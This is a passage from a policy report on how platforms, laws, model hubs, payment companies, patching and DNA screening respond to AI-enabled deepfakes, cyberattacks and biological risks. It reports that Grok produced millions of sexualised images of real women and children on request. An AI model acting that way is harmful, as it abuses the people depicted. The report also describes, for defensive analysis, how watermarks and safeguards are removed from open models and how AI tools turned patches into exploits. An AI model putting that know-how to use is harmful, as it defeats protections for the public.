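By late October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were installing StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK instead, which lets them avoid enforcement by Ofcom but leaves a British victim's picture visible to people in other countries.

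### Signed metadata and watermarks

Labels are meant for fakes that deceive people, such as an invented video of a politician or a disaster. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. The standard works in four steps.

1. The generator writes a record stating which tool made the file.
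2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the content and adds it to the record.
3. The company that runs the generator signs the record with a private key and attaches it to the file.
4. The platform checks the signature, recalculates the hash to see whether anyone has altered the file, and shows the viewer a label.

The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the record can still be lost easily. A screenshot doesn't contain it, and many websites discard such data when they compress an upload.

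A generator adds a watermark by making tiny changes to the picture's pixels that people can't see but matching software can detect. The watermark usually survives a screenshot and some compression, though heavy editing can destroy it.

Locally run open models often add neither a signature nor a watermark. The signing software normally runs separately from the model, so a user can leave it out. The developer can't include its private key in the download, because anyone could extract the key and sign whatever they liked. Most watermarks are also added in a separate step, which a user can delete from the program. In 2023 researchers at Meta trained an image generator to produce watermarked pictures without a separate step, but others later removed the watermark by fine-tuning the model further.

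A platform can therefore infer very little from a missing mark, because the picture may be a real photograph or may come from a generator that doesn't mark its images.

### How often platforms show the label

Platforms often fail to display a label even when a generator marks its output. For Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* (October 2025), journalists posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%).

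Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the results of a second audit in March 2026, which used more than 200 new items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Labelling fails partly because companies mark their files differently. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news media standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's generator uses an older kind of tag. Instagram recognised some of the pictures with this tag, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

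Other marks are lost during upload. The AI Incident Database includes a *Washington Post* test in which reporters uploaded one signed video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. None kept the signed data, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was synthetic.

These were easy cases, because the journalists used well-known closed tools and did not try to hide anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of deceptive fakes come from tools that mark their output, and that platforms label half of the marked files. Viewers would see a label on only a quarter of the fakes. The proportion would be lower if deceivers chose tools that helped them avoid labels, which they have good reason to do.

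From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data and show it to users. That should help with files that carry this data, but it can't help with files that never had it.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

When people see a label, it changes what they believe more than what they say they will do. In two experiments published in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claim that came with the image, but labels saying only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

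Such labels also cast doubt on true information. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third of that of labelling headlines false. Labelling content as AI-generated is a poor substitute for labelling whether it is true, because an accurate charity report may use AI illustrations and a misleading post may use a real photograph from another war.

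A deepfake can also influence people who have been clearly warned about it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, after telling them the video was fake. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

Labelling only some fakes may make the unlabelled ones more convincing. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checking warning, people were more likely to believe the false ones that didn't. AI labels could have the same effect if viewers come to expect them. All these experiments took place in surveys, where people read more carefully than they do on a phone, and none measured whether fewer people were defrauded or misled in real life.

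### Automatic detectors

A platform can also look for signs of AI in the content itself, which is the only option for most unmarked files. Detectors are trained on real and fake media, and they tend to do worse on fakes unlike those in their training data.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on images, audio and video that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% lower on the images, 48% lower on the audio and 50% lower on the video than they had on older test collections, by a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic experts. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors offered by 13 AI companies, found six, and fooled all but one.

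When nearly all uploads are real, even an accurate detector will flag mostly real posts, as human viewers do. Platforms can reasonably use a detector to choose posts for a person to check, but automatically deleting every flagged post would remove many genuine pictures.

### Grok on X

X has the same owner as Grok, the closed model built into it. From late December 2025, users replied to photos of women and children by asking Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

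The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a larger estimate that also covered men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which suggests that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised. The group classified the sample with an AI tool and did not look at the requests. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the total therefore mixes altered photos of real people with images of invented people.

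Someone who makes a fake nude with an open model has to install the model, generate the picture and upload it to a platform that may refuse it. On X, users only had to post a single public reply, and the company responsible for removing the images was also producing them. Image matching could not have helped much because every picture was new.

Because X and Grok had the same owner, X could also change the generator for every user at once, which no platform can do with open models. It was slow to do so. On 9 January xAI, which developed Grok, restricted image editing to paying users, who could still use it for abuse. Five days later, X restricted the undressing of real people in images.

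Ofcom's investigation into X, opened on 12 January, does not include xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content or search the web. Osborne Clarke explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search multiple websites and does not generate pornography. The April 2026 law lets ministers close this gap. In the United States, the 48-hour removal duty did not yet apply in January, and even now each woman would have to report each picture to the company whose product made it.

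### Wrongful removal, private groups and late removal

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the Take It Down Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". Platforms have two days to act, face large fines for leaving an image up and cannot be held liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. The Act gives the uploader no right to appeal. Pfefferkorn fears that people will use the Act against sex workers, trans people and political speech, and expects the government to enforce it less strictly against companies that officials like.

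The European rules on explanations and appeals answer part of this objection, though they burden platforms. Human review can catch many mistakes in image matching. StopNCII never sees the pictures, so it can't confirm that a hash comes from an intimate image, and a malicious user could submit the hash of a news photograph. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore advises more human review when nobody has verified the hashes or when a platform sets its system to accept looser matches.

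Such checking need not be expensive. As an invented example, suppose a platform scans 100 million harmless images a day and wrongly matches one in a million, while also correctly matching 300 abuse images. A quarter of the 400 matches would be wrong, but a small team could check them all. The platform could hide each matched image until someone had checked it, so the victim would not have to wait for the review.

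Abusive pictures are harder to police in private messages. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that, according to the FTC's guidance, the American law can cover messaging services. But a victim can't report a picture in a group she can't see, and with end-to-end encryption the company can't see it either. In Britain, Ofcom isn't allowed to recommend automated scanning of private messages in its codes. Recipients can still report the picture or warn the victim, so in closed groups a lot depends on whether members are willing to do so.

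Removal also comes after people have seen the image. If interest in a post fades at a steady rate, the share of views that removal prevents is:

share of views prevented = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the number of hours the post stays up and h is the number of hours it takes for the rate of new views to halve. Suppose h is 12, an invented figure. Removal after 25 hours, the longest X took to act on the copyright reports, would prevent 24% of views. Removal after 48 hours would prevent 6%, or 2% if the victim took a day to find the post and X removed it 48 hours after the report.

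This understates the value of late removal, because a picture that stays online can turn up years later when an employer searches for the woman's name. But it does suggest that shortening the deadline would help more than perfect compliance with the present one. Hashing an image in advance avoids the delay if the victim has a copy, but most people who appear in deepfakes don't know the picture exists until someone else has seen it. Li points out that under the law, victims must still search for the images themselves, report them and start again when they reappear.

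### Did deepfake posting fall?

The best evidence on outcomes comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which studied three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, making it almost certain to become law. A week later, MrDeepfakes closed after losing a key service provider.

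To estimate what would have happened otherwise, the researchers weighted each forum's other pornography sections so that their average closely matched its deepfake section before the vote. They then measured how far the deepfake section diverged from that average afterwards. They repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted it, and ranked the changes by their size relative to the gap between each section and its average before the vote.

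| Section | Posts per week compared with the estimate | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Posting rose clearly in three sections, and the changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 threads from the 4chan board, 86% opened with a request for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

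The law probably did not cause the whole rise. Site A's rise began in March, before the vote, and 4chan was recovering from an 11-day outage. Image and video generators also improved during 2025, which would have increased posting of deepfakes but not of other pornography. The study is much stronger evidence against a large fall in posting on these forums, where the researchers saw no sign that anyone was removing posts.

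Their data end almost eight months before the 48-hour duty began, so they reflect the threat of prosecution and the loss of one large site, but not compulsory removal. The duty is most likely to work on mainstream platforms, which have lawyers, revenue and a reputation to protect. No comparable before-and-after study of those platforms appears to exist yet. Ofcom plans to report next summer on whether British women and girls are any safer online.

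## Model hubs, app stores and payment companies

Deleting an image doesn't stop the tool that made it, which is usually a ready-made website or app. The companies the tool's operator depends on can make it harder to find and less profitable by refusing to do business with the operator.

### From base model to paying customer

An open model usually reaches a paying customer in six steps.

1. A developer publishes a base model, such as Stable Diffusion.
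2. Somebody fine-tunes it to produce pornography or one person's likeness.
3. They upload the new version to a model hub, where others can download it or run it online.
4. An operator builds a website or app around such a model, so that a visitor only has to upload a photo.
5. Advertisements, search results and forum posts bring visitors in.
6. Visitors buy credits or a subscription through a payment company.

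Operators of undressing apps seldom say which model they use, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that traces the apps back to their models. However, Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two leading sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family.

Undressing sites rely heavily on well-known companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 of these sites in 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Customers also do some of the marketing. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied six Reddit forums where 1,543 users mentioned a commercial undressing app, and two-thirds of them posted a referral link.

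| Link in the chain | Who can refuse to help | Usual way round |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The hub | Another hub or an archive |
| Website | Hosting and sign-in companies | Another supplier |
| App | Apple and Google | A website |
| Finding customers | Social media companies, search engines | Referral links, new advertising accounts |
| Payment | Card networks and payment processors | Cryptocurrency, intermediaries |

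Few of these companies act without pressure from journalists, prosecutors or regulators. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to drop sellers of sexual deepfakes.

### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

Civitai opened in 2022 and had about 3 million registered users by November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). At first it banned sexual images of real people but allowed AI models trained to depict them. In 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* showed that this rule was weak because users could combine a harmless-looking model of an actress with a pornographic one, either on Civitai or on their own computers.

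Late in 2023 Civitai added "bounties", which let users pay others to make a model or image. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests and found that 323 were for a real person's likeness, including 289 for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but a buyer could use the combining trick on the rest. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but such requests continued.

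Payment companies had more effect. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content in April 2025. It also stopped people from earning money with real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). In May it banned models of real people altogether, citing new laws as well as the payment companies (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Despite the April changes, its card payment processor withdrew from 23 May, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

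Before the ban, 33,804 of the 221,304 Civitai files surveyed in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), about 15%, carried a flag for a real person's likeness. By July, users had put more than 5,000 banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is roughly 15% of the flagged files. Nobody knows how many of the others people kept on their own computers or shared privately.

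Others moved to Tensor.Art, a smaller hub. In July it too restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again under pressure from payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

The widest study of what happened next is by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs and found 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses major hubs restrict, mostly pornography and copyrighted characters. Many of these were on CivArchive, which indexes models from other hubs and publishes no content rules. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and 79% of the CivArchive models dating from that month appeared the next day.

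Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, but it could also have been one bulk import, since every CivArchive model in their data came from another hub. Civitai had removed 997 of the 8,318 models the researchers found on CivArchive, and all 997 were still available on CivArchive.

New uploads of restricted models to Civitai barely changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is little evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people, because most of the models counted don't depict real people. A better test would compare how many sexual deepfakes people made before and after the ban, but no one appears to have measured that.

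### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

The hubs' written policies on deepfakes are similar. Wang and colleagues found that all seven hubs with a published policy prohibit or restrict models of real people. Hugging Face, one of the seven, relies heavily on users to report violations, which works badly when an uploader gives a file a meaningless name and no description.

Hugging Face also lets publishers "gate" a model, so that people must log in, share contact details and sometimes wait for approval before downloading it. Gating suits a laboratory that wants to share a risky model with other researchers, but because publishers decide whether to use it, it won't restrain a publisher who wants a deepfake model to spread.

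The company has more control over Spaces, small web apps that run on its own servers. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics gave each of the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the same person topless. Seven produced the image. Of the requests it monitored on Spaces, 73% were sexual, and most of those were attempts to undress or sexualise somebody. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the output.

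Visitors could not remove a filter from Spaces, although they can remove one from a downloaded model. AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to produce such images, so Hugging Face would not have to wait for reports.

The seven models could remove the clothes from a photo of a stranger without any fine-tuning. Civitai bans models of particular people, but the ban will matter less as general image editors make such models unnecessary.

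### Advertisements, lawsuits and app stores

Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a group of undressing apps, in June 2025 and promised stricter checks on advertisements. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* says its reporting contributed to the lawsuit and led to the removal of thousands of advertisements. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 more advertisements for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and early December.

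San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of AI nudifiers directly. The case grew from 16 websites in August 2024 to 22 tools by February 2026, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). In June 2025 Chiu's office said that ten sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California.

App stores can remove a tool from millions of phones at once. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, though presumably many of those downloads were for ordinary photo editing. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

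Apple has since banned apps that make intimate images of people without consent and forbidden developers from hiding harmful features from its reviewers, according to *Deepfake Protection* (2026), an article by the face-recognition company CaraComp. An undressing service that loses its app can still send customers to its website. A large company has more to lose from a ban, and Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes.

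Despite this pressure, traffic to undressing sites has not visibly fallen. Ten leading sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. In October 2026 the most visited sites received more than 38 million visits, 6.3 million of them from the EU. The two lists may contain different sites, so the almost fourfold increase may not reflect the change in total traffic. The figures also do not show what traffic would have been without the lawsuits and removals.

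### Laws against the tools themselves

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that on the same day officials asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services.

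That morning, nine of the ten most visited sites still opened in Germany and Italy. Their main precaution was making users tick a box or click through a warning about consent. Mantzarlis's team tested ten sites with an AI-generated photo, and none rejected it for its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

An invented person cannot refuse consent, so the test does not prove that the sites broke the law. The investigators therefore suggest a legal safe harbour that would let testers use photos that real people have volunteered of themselves.

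American state laws on intimate deepfakes mostly punish individuals. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that five explicitly regulated technology companies or their products. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool's makers designed it to do. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue a developer if its image generator lacked reasonable safeguards and somebody used it to make a deepfake. That law might apply to the publisher of an open model whose safeguards users can delete.

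Minnesota has since banned websites and apps from offering AI undressing altogether. *New Minnesota law bans AI 'nudification' apps* (Sunil, 2026) reports that a court rejected xAI's attempt to block the law and that victims can sue providers. The law covers these services but not the underlying models. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would criminalise creating or supplying undressing tools.

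Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to go further and make app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars check whom they serve. They suggest Britain's "failure to prevent" approach, which already makes companies liable for certain bribery and fraud offences committed on their behalf unless they had proper procedures to stop them. They also want action against "gateway" pages, which place a link to an undressing app beside a politician's portrait. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on such pages.

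Passing a law may change little without enforcement. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for 5,872 national parliamentarians in EU countries and found that exposure to deepfake pornography was no lower where a specific law existed. The study compared countries at a single point in time, and those with a worse problem may have legislated first. Italy's law punishes the person who shares a deepfake but does not restrict the tool used to make it.

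### Casual and determined users

Removal cannot recall a model that has already been released, but it can make models harder to use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) points out that earlier face-swapping programs required considerable technical skill, whereas commercial sites now do the work for the user. Many teenagers who couldn't find such a site presumably wouldn't bother learning to install and run a model, though a man who already trades deepfakes on a forum probably would.

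No study has followed users after a service closed to see whether these two groups behave differently. Experienced users adapt fast. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. They also review earlier research and find that cutting off payments or advertising seldom deterred people for long, because they switched to other ways of making money.

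If removal stops only casual users, it may reduce the number of people making deepfakes much more than the number of images. In an invented example, 90 casual users make 2 images each a month and 10 determined users make 100 each. If removal stops half of the casual users and none of the determined ones, the number of people making deepfakes falls by 45%, but the number of images falls by only 8% (90 of 1,180). The drop in people may matter more to victims, because a casual user is more likely to target a classmate or colleague, while a prolific one may make hundreds of pictures of the same actress.

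If a site offers free trials, losing card payments has less effect on its casual users, who may never need a card. But the operator still needs paying customers to cover the cost of the free images, so the loss could eventually close the site for everyone.

### Private companies as judges

Payment companies can act faster than courts, but they don't have to explain their decisions or limit them to unlawful material. Under their pressure, Civitai also removed fetish images of fictional characters. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found in 2023 that the payment processor Stripe refused lawful adult businesses while serving sites that people used to make deepfakes.

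Hubs can be inconsistent too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that Hugging Face took down models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. In one case a co-founder cited the terms of the underlying software.

Automatic moderation would also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to label models by reading their descriptions, and when people checked a sample, about 12% of the harmful labels were wrong. A hub that deleted every model with such a label would remove many legitimate ones. Deleting every model that can undress someone would be worse, because that would include most of the image editors AI Forensics tested. Researchers also need some harmful models, for instance to train deepfake detectors. A hub could restrict access to those models instead of deleting them, tell uploaders why, and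 let them appeal.

Strict rules can send models to hubs with none, but those hubs may still depend on other companies for storage. CivArchive, for example, has no rules but stores few files itself. Its main archive is on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore disable many of CivArchive's links by closing a few hundred accounts. The archivists could upload the files elsewhere, but only if they found another company willing to store them.

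## Defences against cyber and biological attacks

Payment companies and app stores can hurt a business that sells undressing apps, but they have little hold over someone who breaks into a hospital network or tries to make a pathogen, because that person doesn't need customers. The people best placed to stop such attacks are the software makers who repair the flaws attackers use, network operators, and companies that make DNA to order. Their defences work the same way whichever AI model the attacker used, whether or not its weights were public.

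These defences take time to put in place. Open models trail closed ones by months, and AISI describes this gap as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In 2026 several companies tried to use that time.

### How a repair reaches a computer

Many attacks depend on a flaw in software. Removing one takes five steps.

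1. A researcher or an AI model finds a possible flaw.
2. Somebody checks that it is real and reports it privately to the software's maintainers.
3. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch.
4. They release the patch in an update.
5. Each user or organisation installs the update.

An attack that relies on the flaw fails only on computers that have reached the fifth step. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to install the patch.

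Network operators can also add protection that doesn't depend on any one patch. A second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, and detailed logs help staff notice an intruder. The simulated network that Kimi K3 broke into had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show whether these measures would have stopped the model.

### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude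 model.

Anthropic also searched open-source programs for flaws, many of them maintained by volunteers. Its published running totals for this work include flaws found by its other models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaw found | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

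Checking and patching flaws now evidently takes longer than finding them. Nearly seven months into the project, Anthropic had reported 13% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. The six outside security firms that check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them can't keep up, and some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so the share patched should rise.

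The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early results. He complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, was harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September.

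That figure probably makes progress look slower than it was. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. By November the dashboard's total had risen by 208. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) adds that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes may be the project's largest benefit, but outsiders can't check them.

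VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean either that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders repaired them in time.

Critics have better evidence on the quality of the reports. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers see no need to fix. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. In October Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them, which leaves maintainers to check the reports themselves (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Of 34 such reports published by the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data,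 maintainers decided that 19 did not describe security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the company's code-checking tool scanned more than 30,000 collections of code between March and June. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's automatic count was above 500,000. The announcement doesn't break these down by severity, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's totals. Companies can usually repair their own code faster than volunteers can deal with a stranger's report. Therefore, for open-source projects, OpenAI pays security researchers to check the findings and help write the patches. In their first five days, the researchers found hundreds of possible problems, and projects accepted dozens of patches.

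Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win prizes for attacking fully updated software, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that had been found with GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The timing suggests that several contestants had planned to use that flaw and that the one patch stopped their attacks, though they may have withdrawn for other reasons.

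Early access also deals with the problem Hugging Face had in July, when closed models refused to help its investigators. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for vetted defenders: the lower removes the filters that block legitimate security work, and the higher provides GPT-5.6-Cyber. This model completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model. OpenAI used it to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, and in August was still working with others to report and repair them.

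### Installing the patch before attackers can use it

A patch also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Attackers can then target everybody who hasn't updated. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. Working out an attack from a patch used to take an expert weeks.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI shortens this work in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave Claude models 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and asked for working exploits. Mythos Preview built its first in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. It also built working exploits for eight of 21 Windows flaws without the source code, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, and a real attacker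 would still have to reach a victim's computer and avoid detection.

Users get patches much more slowly than that.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | 2 weeks on average |
| Mozilla releases a Firefox repair after it appears in the public code | 19 days (median) |
| Microsoft's automatic service delivers a patch to 90% of enrolled Windows devices | 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |
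| Organisations finish patching a known flaw | 43 days (median) |
| Mythos Preview turns a Firefox patch into an exploit | Under an hour for the fastest |
| Open models match closed ones at hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The 43-day figure comes from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. It was up from 32 days a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as used by attackers, down from 38%. Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so the strongest AI models of 2026 did not cause this decline.

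The two weeks for writing a patch, the 19 days for releasing it and the 43 days for installing it add up to 76 days, or about two and a half months. The figures describe different software and different organisations, so the sum is only a rough guide. It suggests that defenders could repair a typical flaw before open models catch up, if somebody reported it promptly. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic found hadn't reached the maintainers after nearly seven months, and many organisations take far longer than the median to install a patch.

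The preparation time also helps only with flaws that defenders find during it. Once an open model can do what Mythos Preview did, attackers may need only hours after each new patch to exploit the flaw it fixes, while a typical organisation needs weeks to install it. This may already be happening on a small scale. Claude Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 roughly matches on AISI's short hacking tasks, built one of the Firefox exploits. Defenders therefore need to use the time to become permanently faster at patching, as well as to repair old flaws.

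There has been some progress towards fixing software flaws faster. Mozilla now releases its small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The order lets agencies postpone work on less serious flaws, which should make the deadline easier to meet (CISA, 2026). It doesn't apply to private hospitals or water companies.

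Some equipment will never receive patches within three days. Factory controls and medical devices often have fixed maintenance dates, or depend on manufacturers that are slow to issue updates. Xiao and colleagues suggest writing important programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, which would remove whole classes of flaws. That takes much longer than installing a patch, but it would protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

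### Screening DNA orders

A language model can explain how to work with a pathogen, but it can't supply the physical material. Laboratories commonly order the DNA they need from specialist companies, which can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones even if the customer got advice from a model without safeguards. This defence is separate from filtering biology out of a model's training data, which limits what the model can explain.

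When an order arrives, software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a biologist examines the order, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks who the customer is, whether they belong to a real institution and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and alert the authorities.

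The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen both orders and customers, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They would probably receive a smaller share of malicious orders, because someone with bad intentions has a reason to look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

The law does not yet close that gap in the United States, the European Union or Britain.

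- **United States:** A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The framework did not cover purchases made without federal money. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed a law that would require suppliers to screen.
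- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The European Parliament and member governments have to approve such a law before it can take effect.
- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers can choose whether to follow it.

Screening can fail even at companies that do it. In a 2023 exercise, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent test orders to 38 suppliers, many of which belonged to the industry group, and 36 filled them. The exercise tested the whole process, including the companies' decisions about which customers to trust.

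In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested the screening programs by themselves and reported that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the programs did not reliably recognise. Before publishing, they told the programs' makers and worked with them on a fix. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the altered versions that the researchers judged most likely to work. The researchers based that judgement on computer predictions and made none of the proteins.

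Repairing DNA screening programs resembles patching a software flaw, but a few dozen DNA suppliers can update their screening far more easily than millions of computer owners can install a patch. The 97% figure applies only to suppliers that use the repaired programs, and only to the kind of change that the team tested.

### Resilience and its slowest parts

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for relying more on such defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which they think limits what aligning models or stopping their spread can achieve. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central". They still think slowing change can provide valuable time.

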